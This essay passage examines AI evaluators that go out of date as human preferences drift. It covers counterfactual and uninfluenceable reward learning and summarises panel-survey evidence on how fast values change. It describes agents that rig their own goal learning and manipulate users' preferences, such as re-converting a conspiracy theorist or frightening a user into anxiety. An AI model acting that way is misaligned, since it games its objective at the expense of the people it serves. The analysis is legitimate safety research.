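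They consider the *simulated default policy* the most principled method. The designers choose a policy they trust, simulate how Z would develop if the system followed it, and score actions with the result. The simulation can include feedback that a simple rule would miss, such as Ruth reading more defence articles because her friends now talk about defence. But it contains only the events its designers put in, so if an unforeseen shock occurs, someone has to add it and estimate its effect on people like Ruth.

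Everitt and colleagues' *counterfactual reward function* works this way. Their agent optimizes the reward function that it predicts the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user responds can predict that the user would have told it to value diamonds, so it collects diamonds from the start. The advantage over re-reading is that the agent can plan for several reward functions it might have later, while the snapshot agent plans only for the one it has. But this requires the causes of the user's judgments to be learnable and to work the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. A war might well break that assumption if it changes how Ruth responds to news as well as what news there is.

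The idea belongs to a wider family of methods in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020). The paper asks when an agent that learns its goal as it acts can manipulate what it learns, and it defines two desirable properties. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent's actions can't affect which goal it infers, though they may affect how quickly it does so. *Unriggability* is a weaker, algebraic restriction on how the process updates, and an unriggable process can still be influenced. For example, if two goals are equally likely and the agent arranges to hear the opposite of the truth, the average of what it learns stays the same, but it learns the wrong goal every time. Armstrong and colleagues show that when a process lacks even unriggability, the agent may accept a guaranteed loss under every goal it might have, just to push its learning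 in a convenient direction.

In one simulation, an agent can find out its goal by asking a mother or a father. The mother gives the correct answer, but the father is nearer. A standard learner asks the father and, by its own measure, does better than the alternative, but its true reward is only 2.45. A counterfactual learner asks the mother instead.

Whether such a learner keeps up with drift depends on the counterfactual question its designers chose. "What would Ruth have said on day one, if we had asked her without interfering?" captures only her initial preferences. "What would she say today, if the assistant had been idle all this time?" also captures how the war has changed them. Even then, the procedure for finding her preferences stays fixed. Armstrong and colleagues warn that uninfluenceable learning requires designers to specify a lot rigorously in advance. If the process is "asking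 a parent", they have to define "asking" and "parent". For Ruth, they might define the process as her predicted answers to a particular questionnaire. If nobody thought to include rearmament in year one, the evaluator will track her views on the other topics but miss her views on that one.

Everitt and colleagues also describe *direct learning*, in which the agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and the user's statements as evidence about it. In their model this fact does not change over time, so old and new answers count as evidence about the same thing. Suppose a simple learner of this kind has 300 answers from when Ruth's support was 0.2 and 100 from after it reached 0.8. It would estimate her support as (300 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.8) ÷ 400 = 0.35, which does not match her views at any time before or after the war. Designers could let the hidden preferences change over time,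 but they would then have to specify how, which amounts to writing a forecast rule.

For most of these methods, designers must choose when the counterfactual begins. The forecast and the simulations in the table start on day one, so they exclude the assistant's 0.1, but their errors can build up over five years. The formulas of Farquhar and colleagues restart from the current state at each decision. This limits the build-up of errors to the planning horizon, but every later calculation takes Ruth's 0.8 as given. Krakovna and colleagues faced the same choice with their two inaction baselines.

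### When a frozen evaluator does more than lag

When an evaluator falls behind, the person gets a few years of unsuitable articles. An agent that acts on the outdated evaluator can also change the person, sometimes back to how they were before.

Carroll and colleagues call scoring by a frozen evaluator the *initial-reward objective*. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers froze the evaluator, it gives 100 for each step on which the agent shows him conspiracy material and −100 for each step on which it doesn't. There is a small chance that he recovers and returns to his usual scores of −100 for the material and 10 for being left alone. Showing him the material once more would then convert him again.

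Using these payoffs, we can compare two policies over the next five steps.

| Whose scores we use | Show him the material | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen evaluator | 500 | −500 |
| Bob as he is just after recovering | −500 | 50 |
| Bob's own approval at each step | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 50 |

The agent returns Bob to his old preferences, and the articles it shows him undo his recovery. This is worse than boring him with articles he had outgrown, which would already have been a failure of the lagging evaluator. Afterwards nothing looks wrong. Bob's approval is high, and if the designers repeated their original questions to check for drift, his answers would match the evaluator perfectly, because his preferences have returned to the ones it represents.

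The agent can convert Bob without any incentive to control his mind. The frozen evaluator rewards it for showing the material, and his conversion is a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues' recipe removes the incentive to use Z as a means, but they claim it is safe only if Z is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at Z are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political opinions might be fairly stable, since people already hold them against influence from many directions. But they also describe an unstable case, in which the content that a user's current outlook makes most interesting would also radicalize them. Carroll and colleagues therefore define an incentive for influence more broadly, to cover any objective whose best policies all change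 the person's natural course, deliberately or not.

A frozen evaluator can also give an AI system an incentive to deliberately stop people from changing. Carroll and colleagues consider a version of the cooking game *Overcooked* in which a robot helps a human player fill orders and people come to like whatever they do. The player initially cares about the score and about delivering plates. While crossing the kitchen, the player notices that carrying an onion back to the pot would be easy and good for the score. But doing so once would shift the player's preferences partway toward carrying onions, and the player would then deliver fewer plates. A robot scored by the player's initial preferences therefore gains by blocking the way to the pot.

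This happens even though the robot's evaluator ignores every change in the player's tastes, because the robot still predicts what the player will *do*, and that depends on their tastes. Freezing only the scoring therefore gives less protection than designers might think. Everitt and colleagues rule the problem out by assuming that the reward function cannot directly affect the rest of the state. That is reasonable for a reward function stored in a computer but false for a person, whose preferences constantly affect the world. The path-specific recipe deals with the problem by using the default Z in the predictions as well as the scores, so that blocking the player does not change the plates the robot expects.

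Carroll and colleagues give the name Derek to the would-be poet in Parfit's example. The initial-reward objective favours pushing him into poetry and encouraging him forever afterwards, because on day one he would have scored all of it highly. Once he has to live as a poet, he scores it at −10 a step, or −1,000 over 100 steps, while the evaluator records each step as a success.

The assistant caused Derek's change of heart by giving him what he wanted, so the change isn't exogenous drift. A frozen evaluator ignores it just as it would ignore a war. Designers can't assume that ignoring induced drift is the cautious option. Carroll and colleagues show that the resulting loss, measured by how the person feels at the time, can be arbitrarily large.

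A further, less plausible example makes the mechanism clear. A man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The best policy under his initial preferences is to frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, because he will then drink two. This outcome is perfect by his original standard but scores −5 by his new one, which includes the anxiety. The frozen evaluator leads the agent to move him away from the preferences it encodes because he would never satisfy them while he held them.

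Re-reading the snapshot at each decision helps with some of this. When Bob recovers by chance, the next reading shows that he dislikes conspiracies, and the agent leaves him alone. Once Derek is a miserable poet, the next reading shows that too, and the assistant stops encouraging him. But the assistant still pushes him into poetry in the first place, because he is ambitious at that point. If he then gives up poetry and his ambition returns, it will push him into poetry again.

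### What the natural-shifts objective repairs

Carroll and colleagues also consider an objective that follows the natural baseline. They call it the *natural-shifts reward*, and it maximizes the expected value of

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

At each step, the formula scores the action according to each state of mind the person might be in by now without the system, and weights each score by the probability of that state of mind.

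Like a frozen evaluator, a counterfactual evaluator favours restraint for the ordinary Bob, who would have kept disliking conspiracies without the agent. The two differ when Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist. A frozen evaluator then favours giving him conspiracy material for ever. In the example, however, Bob returns to his natural state as soon as the agent does nothing. If we work through the payoffs from that starting point, the counterfactual evaluator favours conspiracy material at the first step, when he would still have wanted it, and restraint at every step after that.

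The repair depends on keeping the original starting point. Suppose the agent replans at each step and restarts the natural baseline from Bob as he is then. The first action in each plan is to give him what he wants now, so the agent shows him the material. This keeps him a conspiracy theorist, so the next baseline also starts from a conspiracy theorist. The agent never carries out the second step of its plan, in which it would have held back. Carroll and colleagues' table of best policies under replanning confirms that the agent influences Bob whenever it finds him already influenced.

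The formula has a second problem, which matters more for Ruth than for Bob. It averages over what *might* have happened without the system, while the ideal path-specific score uses what did happen, because the two worlds share the same ε. Suppose the designers gave the war a 10 per cent chance. A column in favour of rearmament scores −1 for a peacetime Ruth and 1 for a wartime Ruth. Under the natural-shifts formula as written, the column scores 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, even after the war has started. To fix this, the designers would have to update the probabilities for the war but not for anything the assistant has done. This is difficult because their evidence about Ruth's wartime opinions comes from Ruth after she has been reading what the assistant chose.

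The objective doesn't help Derek. Without the assistant, he would have kept wanting to be a poet without becoming one, so the natural baseline contains only a Derek who wants to be a poet. The evaluator applies that Derek's preferences at every step, which pushes the Derek who doesn't want to be a poet into poetry. The objective doesn't help the anxious water drinker either, because without the assistant he would have kept wanting two units.

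The natural baseline fails on clickbait for the same reason. In Carroll and colleagues' example, clickbait pleases users at first and then leaves them disillusioned with all the recommendations. The default is ordinary news, which never disillusions them. The natural baseline therefore scores clickbait by the preferences users would have now if they had seen only ordinary news. Those users would still trust the recommendations and enjoy clickbait, so the best policy under this baseline is to serve it every time.

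Judging an AI by the preferences people would have had without it also keeps it from helping them change for the better. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through her phone. An AI trainer could nudge her to exercise, and once she had more energy she would be glad it had. But without the trainer she would have stayed tired and not wanted the nudges, so the trainer doesn't send them. Carroll and colleagues consider this roughly acceptable because nagging her could be paternalistic, although it leaves the trainer with little use.

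Derek and the clickbait readers need an evaluator that takes into account how they feel about what the system has actually done to them. Carroll and colleagues try this by scoring each step by the person's real current preferences, while allowing only policies that leave the natural course of those preferences unchanged. Derek then stays out of poetry and the readers get ordinary news. But in most of their examples, the only policy left is to do nothing. This rule would probably prevent Ruth's assistant from choosing even a good newspaper for her, since almost anything she reads for five years will affect what she is likely to end up thinking.

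## How fast human preferences change

The amount Ruth's preferences changed in five years was chosen to suit the example. Real people may change faster or more slowly, and any measured rate depends on what the researchers asked about and how long they waited before asking again. A person's answers can vary from day to day because of noise, or their preferences can change permanently. A population's opinions can also shift without any of its members changing their minds. The findings below come from real people, and the illustrative calculations are labelled.

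### Days: the kidney-allocation study

The kidney-transplant study by Keswani and colleagues is the most detailed evidence on change over days. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed every attention check and completed at least three of the five planned sessions, and 132 completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart, and each had 60 choices between two patients described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left to make the six repeated pairs harder to recognize.

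*Response stability* is the share of times a participant gave their own most common answer to a repeated pair. Someone who sees a pair ten times and picks the same patient eight times scores 0.8, and the lowest possible score is 0.5. The study's figure of 6 to 20 per cent for changed answers is therefore the rate at which participants departed from their usual answer. If those departures are random, two of a person's answers to the same pair will differ more often than that. A 20 per cent departure rate means they will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of the time, and a 6 per cent rate means about 11 per cent.

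*Model stability* measures whether a participant weighed the features the same way in each session. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each session's choices, used the models to predict choices on 10,000 random pairs, and calculated how much the predictions agreed beyond chance. For example, if two sessions' models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A participant can have a stable model and unstable responses, because close calls can go either way even when the weights stay the same.

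Splitting the participants at the median on each measure gave 147 who were stable on both, 153 who were unstable on both, and about 50 in each mixed group. Neural networks each trained on one person's choices had error rates that were on average 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a single language model trained on all participants' answers, but this model did worse than the personal ones for every group.

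The researchers also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For participants who were unstable on both measures, errors increased significantly with the number of questions since training in three of the four tests, though the increase was modest. If the logarithm in the researchers' regression is natural, the error rate of a model trained on the first session rises from about 27 per cent after ten further questions to about 31 per cent after 240 for these participants, and from about 15 to 17 per cent for those who were stable on both measures.

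These results don't give a yearly rate of value change. Agreement between a person's session models fell as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12, and tiredness or practice could have produced it. If disagreement were to rise by 2 percentage points over eight days, for example, extending that in a straight line would give a 91-point rise in a year, even though two completely unrelated answers to an evenly balanced question disagree only half the time. Two weeks is also too short to capture most of the things that change people slowly, such as having children. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods.

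People can also revise a judgment within days because they have learned something. In a two-week trial reported in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, eight chatbot users rated their conversations, then rated 71 of them again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. When trust ratings changed, they mostly fell. Participants attributed this to checking the answers and reviewing their options, so their preferences may have stayed the same while they learned that the chatbot's answers were worse than they had thought.

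### Separating noise from drift

To separate noise from drift, researchers need to repeat the same questions after both a short and a long interval. If someone answers them twice in a week, almost all the disagreement between the two sets of answers is noise. If they answer again a year later, any extra disagreement is evidence of drift.

Let D₀ be the rate of disagreement over a very short interval, D(t) the rate after time t, and c(t) the share of her preferences that have reversed by then. Where a preference is unchanged, her two answers disagree at the rate D₀. Where it has reversed, noise makes the answers *agree* at the rate D₀, so they disagree at the rate 1 − D₀. Together,

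D(t) = (1 − c) × D₀ + c × (1 − D₀)

and so

c(t) = (D(t) − D₀) ÷ (1 − 2D₀)

Here are some illustrative figures for Ruth.

| Interval between readings | Answers that disagree | Preferences that have reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Within a week | 12% | 0% (by assumption) |
| One year | 15% | 0.03 ÷ 0.76 = 4% |
| Five years | 25% | 0.13 ÷ 0.76 = 17% |

Comparing only the first and last readings would suggest that a quarter of Ruth's preferences had changed. Subtracting the noise gives 13 per cent, which is a little low because noise also makes some real reversals look like no change.

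Even with 300 questions, a year of drift in one person is hard to detect. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the difference between 12 and 15 per cent is about 2.8 points, nearly as large as the 3-point difference. The five-year difference of 13 points is about four times its standard error. Designers could measure the average yearly rate much more precisely across a thousand people like Ruth, but they couldn't use that average to identify which of Ruth's preferences had changed.

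Taking the readings too close together can also make the estimate of noise too low. If they are an hour apart, Ruth may remember her answers, or the same bad mood may affect both. Several readings over a few weeks would be better. The kidney study has the right design for this, but its published range combines repeats within a session with repeats between sessions.

Many studies report correlations instead of disagreements. If the noise in the two readings is independent, the observed correlation equals the questionnaire's reliability (its correlation with itself over a very short interval) multiplied by the correlation between people's underlying preferences at the two dates. For example, if the reliability is 0.80 and the observed correlation is 0.69, the underlying correlation is 0.69 ÷ 0.80 = 0.86.

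### Years: most changed answers don't last

Two readings a few years apart can't show whether a change lasted, but a third can. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used this to compare two accounts of how adults change. According to the *settled dispositions* model, each person has a fixed baseline and deviates from it temporarily:

answer now = baseline + temporary deviation

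In the *active updating* model, each change carries over into the next answer:

answer now = previous answer + new change

Kiley and Vaisey tested whether people update their views or have settled dispositions, using 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same American adults three times, two years apart, in panels between 2006 and 2014. If people have settled dispositions, their first and second answers predict the third equally well, but if they update, the second predicts it better because it includes whatever has changed since the first. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated the second answer's share of the predictive weight, which is 0.5 if dispositions are completely settled and moves towards 1 as people update. Most of the estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and they found no evidence of updating for 75 of the questions.

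One of the questions was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 (about 11 per cent) gave a different answer the second time. If all those changes had been temporary, about half of the 257 would have kept their new answer at the third interview. 147 did, about 18 more than expected. Kiley and Vaisey take this as evidence that less than 1 per cent of the sample changed their minds for good.

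That count is probably too low, since some of the people who changed for good are already in the half expected to keep their answer by chance. If x people changed for good and the rest split evenly, then x + (257 − x) ÷ 2 = 147, so x = 37. That is 1.6 per cent of the sample, or about one in seven of those who changed their answer. Kiley and Vaisey report lasting change of under 1 per cent over two years for most questions and no more than 5 per cent for any. If they counted this way throughout, the corrected figures would be roughly double, but still small.

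Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied a different statistical method to the same questions. It took account of all three answers instead of only predicting the last. Treating each question in each panel as a separate case, they found that settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of the 536 cases and active updating in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. Some people may still have changed in the cases that favoured settled dispositions, because a few lasting changes are hard to detect among thousands of noisy answers.

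Four years is also a short time. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), Lersch analysed 428 measures from six longer panels in five countries and concluded that people keep changing throughout their lives, but only by a little compared with the stable differences between them. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues tried to settle the disagreement by measuring how much people change. They combined the data from both lines of work, a total of 609 questions, and fitted a straight line to each person's answers over time. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55 to 70 per cent of the variation in answers, lasting personal change for 3 to 8 per cent, and noise or short-term fluctuation for 22 to 37 per cent.

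A share of 3 to 8 per cent compares Ruth's change with the differences between her and everyone else. For her evaluator, the relevant measure is how far she has moved from her own starting point. In a panel with many evenly spaced interviews, positions that change in a straight line over a distance d have a variance of d²/12 around their midpoint. If change of this kind accounts for 5 per cent of the variation, the typical distance between a person's first and last positions is √(12 × 0.05) ≈ 0.77 standard deviations. This calculation is illustrative and may be too high, because lines fitted to noisy answers slope a little by chance. So individuals can move quite far even when most of the disagreement in a society was there before the panel began.

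Edelmann and colleagues also cite a much smaller figure from Lersch's work, an average change of about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. The two results are compatible if changes in opposite directions cancel out in that average. A designer estimating how outdated individual models will become needs the typical size of people's changes, regardless of direction.

The straight lines also leave out temporary changes. If Ruth came to support rearmament during the war and returned to her earlier view when it ended, most of that change would count as fluctuation, but her assistant would have misjudged her throughout the war.

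### Basic values

Studies of basic values show moderate stability over several years. Many use psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts values into ten broad goals, including security, power, tradition and benevolence. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues questioned 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, at four-year intervals, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*. The correlation between earlier and later scores averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. The increase could mean that people's values settle as they leave their early twenties, but it could also occur if people answered more consistently.

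*Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, by Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, cites an earlier study of Australian adults in which correlations over two years ranged from 0.26 for power to 0.58 for self-direction. Differences in how noisily the two studies measured values seem a more likely explanation than drift alone, which would require these adults to have changed far more in two years than the younger group did in four. A correlation is therefore a poor guide to drift unless the same questionnaire's reliability over a short interval is also known.

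Correlations also miss change that everyone shares. If everybody comes to value tradition more by the same amount, the correlation stays at 1, but all their frozen evaluators are out of date. Smallenbroek and colleagues looked for shared change in two German panels, one of 1,209 peace activists and sympathizers over 18 years and one of 19,566 members of the general population over 26. They found that all the broad groups of values changed up to age 40. With age, people cared more about others' welfare and about order and tradition, and less about success and status. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders for three years and had to extrapolate their curves for the rest of adulthood, so the longer panels are better evidence on this point.

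### Which preferences change fastest

How much people's answers change depends heavily on the kind of question. Edelmann and colleagues found the most lasting change in answers about particular leaders and parties, satisfaction with life and personal finances, and the least in religious identification and views on gender roles and civil liberties. In Vaisey and Kiley's reanalysis, the evidence favored active updating in all three panels for only three questions, which asked whether people read a newspaper, kept a gun at home or went to bars. These are behaviors, and someone who has bought a gun usually still has it two years later.

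Some of this isn't a change in values. In Kiley and Vaisey's work, answers about confidence in the leadership of the executive branch showed the most updating of any question, but the strongest evidence came from the panel in which the presidency changed hands between the first two interviews. People were judging a different president, perhaps by the same standards as before. An evaluator that took the current president as an input might have accounted for this.

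The rate of change also varies with age and education. Where Kiley and Vaisey found a consistent age difference, younger adults usually updated more than older ones, and on political ideology the evidence of updating disappeared after 30. Edelmann and colleagues compared American graduates with non-graduates and found that lasting change was relatively less important among graduates for more than 80 per cent of questions. Designers who estimated the rate of change from middle-aged graduates would therefore probably underestimate how fast an evaluator for a 20-year-old goes out of date.

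This evidence covers little of what Ruth's assistant does. The panels cover abortion, trust and churchgoing, and Kiley and Vaisey note that they can't draw conclusions about things like musical styles. A person whose view of civil liberties stays the same for forty years may still tire of cycling after four. The rates of change from these surveys are at best a rough guide to everyday tastes, and I expect they are too low.

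 Tastes have fewer institutions holding them in place than party membership or religion do.

### Decades: changed minds or new people

A population's opinions can change almost completely over decades. Kiley and Vaisey recount that in 1972, more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question.

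Such a series doesn't show how many people changed their minds, because the population also changes as older people die and younger ones reach adulthood. For example, suppose 2 per cent of adults are replaced each year, and 70 per cent of the newcomers support a policy, compared with 30 per cent of those who die. Support then rises by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 percentage points a year, or 24 points over thirty years, even if nobody changes their mind.

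Replacement on this scale is slow and moves in one direction. If support rose ten points in three years, or fell while the newcomers were still the more supportive group, people must have changed their minds, unless the survey had started to reach different people. A reversal in a long series is therefore good evidence that individuals changed, though their beliefs or circumstances may have changed rather than their values.

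Panels follow the same people over time, so they can directly separate individuals changing their minds from younger generations replacing older ones. American opinion and policy shifted considerably on both gay marriage and marijuana legalization, but Kiley and Vaisey found different causes in their data from 2006 to 2014. Many individuals changed their views on gay marriage, at a time when leading politicians were publicly changing theirs. The shift on marijuana came mainly from generational replacement, though this finding is less secure because Vaisey and Kiley's later method detected individuals updating their views on marijuana in at least one of the three panels.

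Whether replacement can make an evaluator outdated depends on whose preferences it models. A model of Ruth can't go out of date this way, since she is still the same person. But a chatbot's reward model trained on judgments from a sample of the public can go out of date through replacement alone, because after twenty years many of its users will have been children when the designers collected the judgments.

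### Whether people foresee their own changes

Designers may not be able to replace these measurements by asking Ruth how long her answers will hold. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson compared how much people expected to change over the next ten years with how much people ten years older remembered changing over the previous ten. The younger groups expected less change in personality, values and tastes than the older groups reported. If people do underestimate how much they will change, Ruth will be too willing to have her evaluator frozen.

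There are two possible objections to the comparison. First, it relies on the older groups' memories, and they may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Second, a good forecast can predict less change than actually occurs. Suppose Ruth's interest in politics is equally likely to rise or fall by 2 points on a ten-point scale. Her best single guess is no change, even though her interest is certain to move by 2 points. To learn how outdated a record of her preferences might become, designers should ask her how far her interest might move in either direction.

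A better test would record people's forecasts and compare them with the same people's answers ten years later. Until designers have such results for the preferences their system uses, Ruth's confidence is weak evidence that her preferences won't change.

### What these rates include

All of these rates combine exogenous and induced drift. Several of the panels run to 2019 or later, so some participants will have spent years getting news and entertainment from recommender systems. The surveys have no comparison group that lived through the same years without these systems, so they can't show how much of the change algorithms caused. Measuring that requires experiments that vary what a system does.

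Slow change doesn't rule out a recommender's influence, since a recommender can also keep people's preferences from changing. The figures in the table are therefore estimates of how fast preferences changed under whatever influences were present, and the natural baseline could be higher or lower.

| Domain | Interval | Amount of change | What it mainly shows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical kidney allocation | Up to two weeks | 6–20% of answers depart from the person's usual one | Noise, with some individual change | Keswani and colleagues |
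| Abortion after rape, US | Two years | 11% change their answer; roughly 1–2% of the sample change for good | Mostly noise | Kiley and Vaisey, with the recalculation above |
| Basic values, Australian adults | Two years | Correlations from 0.26 to 0.58 | Noise and individual change together | An earlier study cited by Smallenbroek and colleagues |
| Basic values, young adults | Four years | Average correlation 0.69, then 0.77 | Noise and individual change together | Vecchione and colleagues |
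| Attitudes, values and behaviors, five countries | Ten years | 0.07 standard deviations on average | Individual change | Lersch, cited by Edelmann and colleagues |
| Attitudes, values and behaviors, five countries | Length of each panel, from a few years to decades | 3–8% of variation from lasting change, 22–37% from fluctuation | Individual change and noise, separated | Edelmann and colleagues |
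| Support for a ban on interracial marriage, US | About three decades | From over 40% to too few to keep asking | Change in a population | Kiley and Vaisey |

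## What an outdated evaluator costs as time passes

Designers can learn from survey panels roughly how far people's preferences move in a few years, but not how much someone loses when an assistant keeps acting on the old ones. Ruth might completely change her mind about which fonts she likes and lose almost nothing, while a small change in how much financial risk she can tolerate could cost her thousands. To track the loss over time, we can reduce her preferences to a single number and try out different kinds of drift. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them on real people.

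### Three kinds of drift

Let θₜ be the point on some scale that suits Ruth best in month t, such as how much of her news should be about defence. Her assistant has a frozen evaluator, so it goes on delivering θ₀. In month t she loses

k(θₜ − θ₀)²

where k sets how much a mismatch matters. Because of the square, a tiny mismatch costs almost nothing and doubling the mismatch quadruples the cost. Most smooth losses look like this close to the ideal point, though not necessarily far from it.

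In *steady drift*, Ruth's ideal point moves by v every month in the same direction. After t months the gap is vt, so she loses kv²t² that month. If the system acts for H months (the horizon), her total loss is kv²H³/3.

In a *random walk*, her ideal point moves each month by an independent step with variance σ², equally likely to go either way. The variances add, so the expected squared gap after t months is σ²t. On average, she loses kσ²t in month t and kσ²H²/2 over the whole horizon.

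In *mean reversion*, she fluctuates around a usual level that never changes. Let s² be the variance of her fluctuations, and let e^(−λt) be the correlation between her positions t months apart. The designers read her preferences at one moment in this fluctuation, so θ₀ and θₜ both differ from her usual level. The expected squared gap is s² + s² − 2s²e^(−λt), and the expected monthly loss is

2ks²(1 − e^(−λt))

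The loss rises at first and then levels off at 2ks².

### The first fifty months

Suppose an assistant that knew Ruth's current preferences would be worth 1 unit a month to her. Let kv² = 0.0004 for steady drift, kσ² = 0.02 for the random walk, and 2ks² = 0.3 with λ = 0.1 for mean reversion. If we scale preferences so that a gap of 1 cancels a month's benefit, her preferences move 0.02 a month under steady drift, and a typical step of the random walk is 0.14.

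| | Steady drift | Random walk | Mean reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in month 12 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Loss in month 25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Loss in month 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Loss in month 100 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| Total over the first 50 months | 17 | 25 | 12 |

Under both steady drift and the random walk, the net benefit reaches zero at month 50, and after that Ruth would be better off without the assistant. By then she has lost 25 of the 50 units under the random walk but only about 17 under steady drift, because the losses from steady drift come later. Under mean reversion she always keeps at least 0.7 units a month, so on average the assistant never becomes harmful.

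Designers who judged the assistant by its accumulated net benefit would switch it off far too late. That total stays positive until month 87 under steady drift and until month 100 under the random walk, but in both cases the assistant has been doing harm since month 50. If Ruth's preferences drifted steadily and also followed a random walk, the two losses would add up and the harm would start around month 31.

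### Why the first year is a poor guide

Over the first year, Ruth loses 1.4 units under the random walk and 1.5 under mean reversion. Designers watching her monthly losses could hardly tell the two apart, but by month 100 the monthly loss under the random walk is nearly seven times as large. Steady drift looks safest in month 12 but causes the largest monthly loss by month 100. To predict the later losses, designers would need to know which process her preferences follow. The panel evidence for settled dispositions suggests mean reversion for most survey attitudes over a few years.

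The way Ruth's preferences change also affects how the designers should build the evaluator. If her preferences fluctuate around a usual level, they should average her answers over a long period. An evaluator frozen at her true usual level would lose only ks² = 0.15 a month, half the monthly loss eventually reached by one frozen at her day-one reading. If her preferences follow a random walk or drift steadily, averaging in old answers makes the evaluator out of date from the start, although it may still be worth doing to reduce noise.

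Higher stakes shorten the assistant's useful life by an amount that depends on how preferences drift. The break-even month is 1/(kσ²) for the random walk and 1/(v√k) for steady drift. If the assistant starts managing Ruth's pension and k quadruples, the break-even month falls from 50 to 12.5 under the random walk and to 25 under steady drift. Under mean reversion, the ceiling on the monthly loss rises to 1.2 units, which exceeds the assistant's monthly benefit, and the assistant becomes harmful around month 18. Mean reversion therefore keeps the assistant from becoming harmful only while 2ks² is below the monthly benefit.

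In all three cases, the expected loss starts at zero and never falls, but it can fall under other kinds of drift. If Ruth only cared about cycling during the Tour de France, an evaluator fitted in July would be accurate again every July. The cubic and quadratic totals also assume that losses can grow without limit. If Ruth can ignore a bad news recommender, her loss in any month has a cap, and the total eventually grows at most linearly with time. Ignoring an assistant that has already spent her money doesn't limit her loss in the same way.

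### A bound for any kind of drift

Designers can bound the loss even if they don't know the drift process. Let dₜ be the largest gap at time t, over all situations and actions, between the old reward function's score and the current one's. Let D be the sum of these gaps over the horizon. Switching between the two reward functions changes any policy's total score by at most D.

Now compare the policy that is best by the old rewards with the one that is best by the current rewards. The second policy's score falls by at most D when we switch from current to old rewards. By the old rewards, the first policy does at least as well as the second. When we switch back to the current rewards, the first policy's score falls by at most D. So

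loss ≤ 2D

A policy that is optimal for the old rewards therefore loses at most twice the summed largest gap. In *BECON*, Bui and Huynh (2026) prove a version of this bound for agents that weigh several objectives, such as speed and energy use, while the user's weights drift. Their version bounds the reward gap by the distance between the old and current weights, and adds terms for drifting safety limits and for errors in predicting costs.

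The loss can reach 2D. Suppose Ruth's old evaluator gives two articles 0.5 each and the assistant picks the first, but she would now give them 0.3 and 0.7. The largest gap, D, is 0.2, and the loss is 0.4. The bound is usually loose, though. If she becomes more cheerful and scores everything 0.2 higher, the bound is still 0.4, even though the assistant's choices are as good as before. The bound is also loose if her opinion changes most about an article the assistant would never show her.

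In the quadratic model, the bound is especially loose when drift is small. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1, k is 1, and Ruth's ideal point has moved from 0.5 to 0.6. Delivering 0.5 now gives her a loss of 0.1² = 0.01. The old and new scores differ most at 0, where the loss has risen from 0.25 to 0.36. The bound is twice that difference, 2 × 0.11 = 0.22, which is 22 times the real loss. A large bound is therefore little evidence of whether the assistant is doing harm, although a small one does guarantee that the loss is small.

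The argument also assumes that the assistant doesn't affect how Ruth's preferences change. If it does, her current rewards depend on which policy the assistant follows, and the designers would need the largest gap that any of those policies could cause.

### What makes the losses larger

In the quadratic model, the loss depends only on how far Ruth's preferences have moved. But it can also depend on how hard the system optimizes. Before she had a child, Ruth didn't care when her parcels arrived, so her evaluator doesn't include delivery times. An assistant that compares three shops will mostly pick ordinary delivery times. One that uses the same evaluator to search ten thousand offers will find that she can save two per cent by taking deliveries at five in the morning, and those deliveries will wake the baby.

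*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The system optimizes a fixed proxy that includes only some of these attributes. If it settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to improve the proxy. The person's preferences never change in this model, but a frozen evaluator becomes incomplete in the same way when someone starts to care about something new.

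One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples is a recommender that affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system does best by setting each to 5, for a total of 20. If it optimizes a proxy that counts only ad revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, those two end up at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of about 14. In their simulation, the overall value rises at first and then falls as the system keeps improving the proxy.

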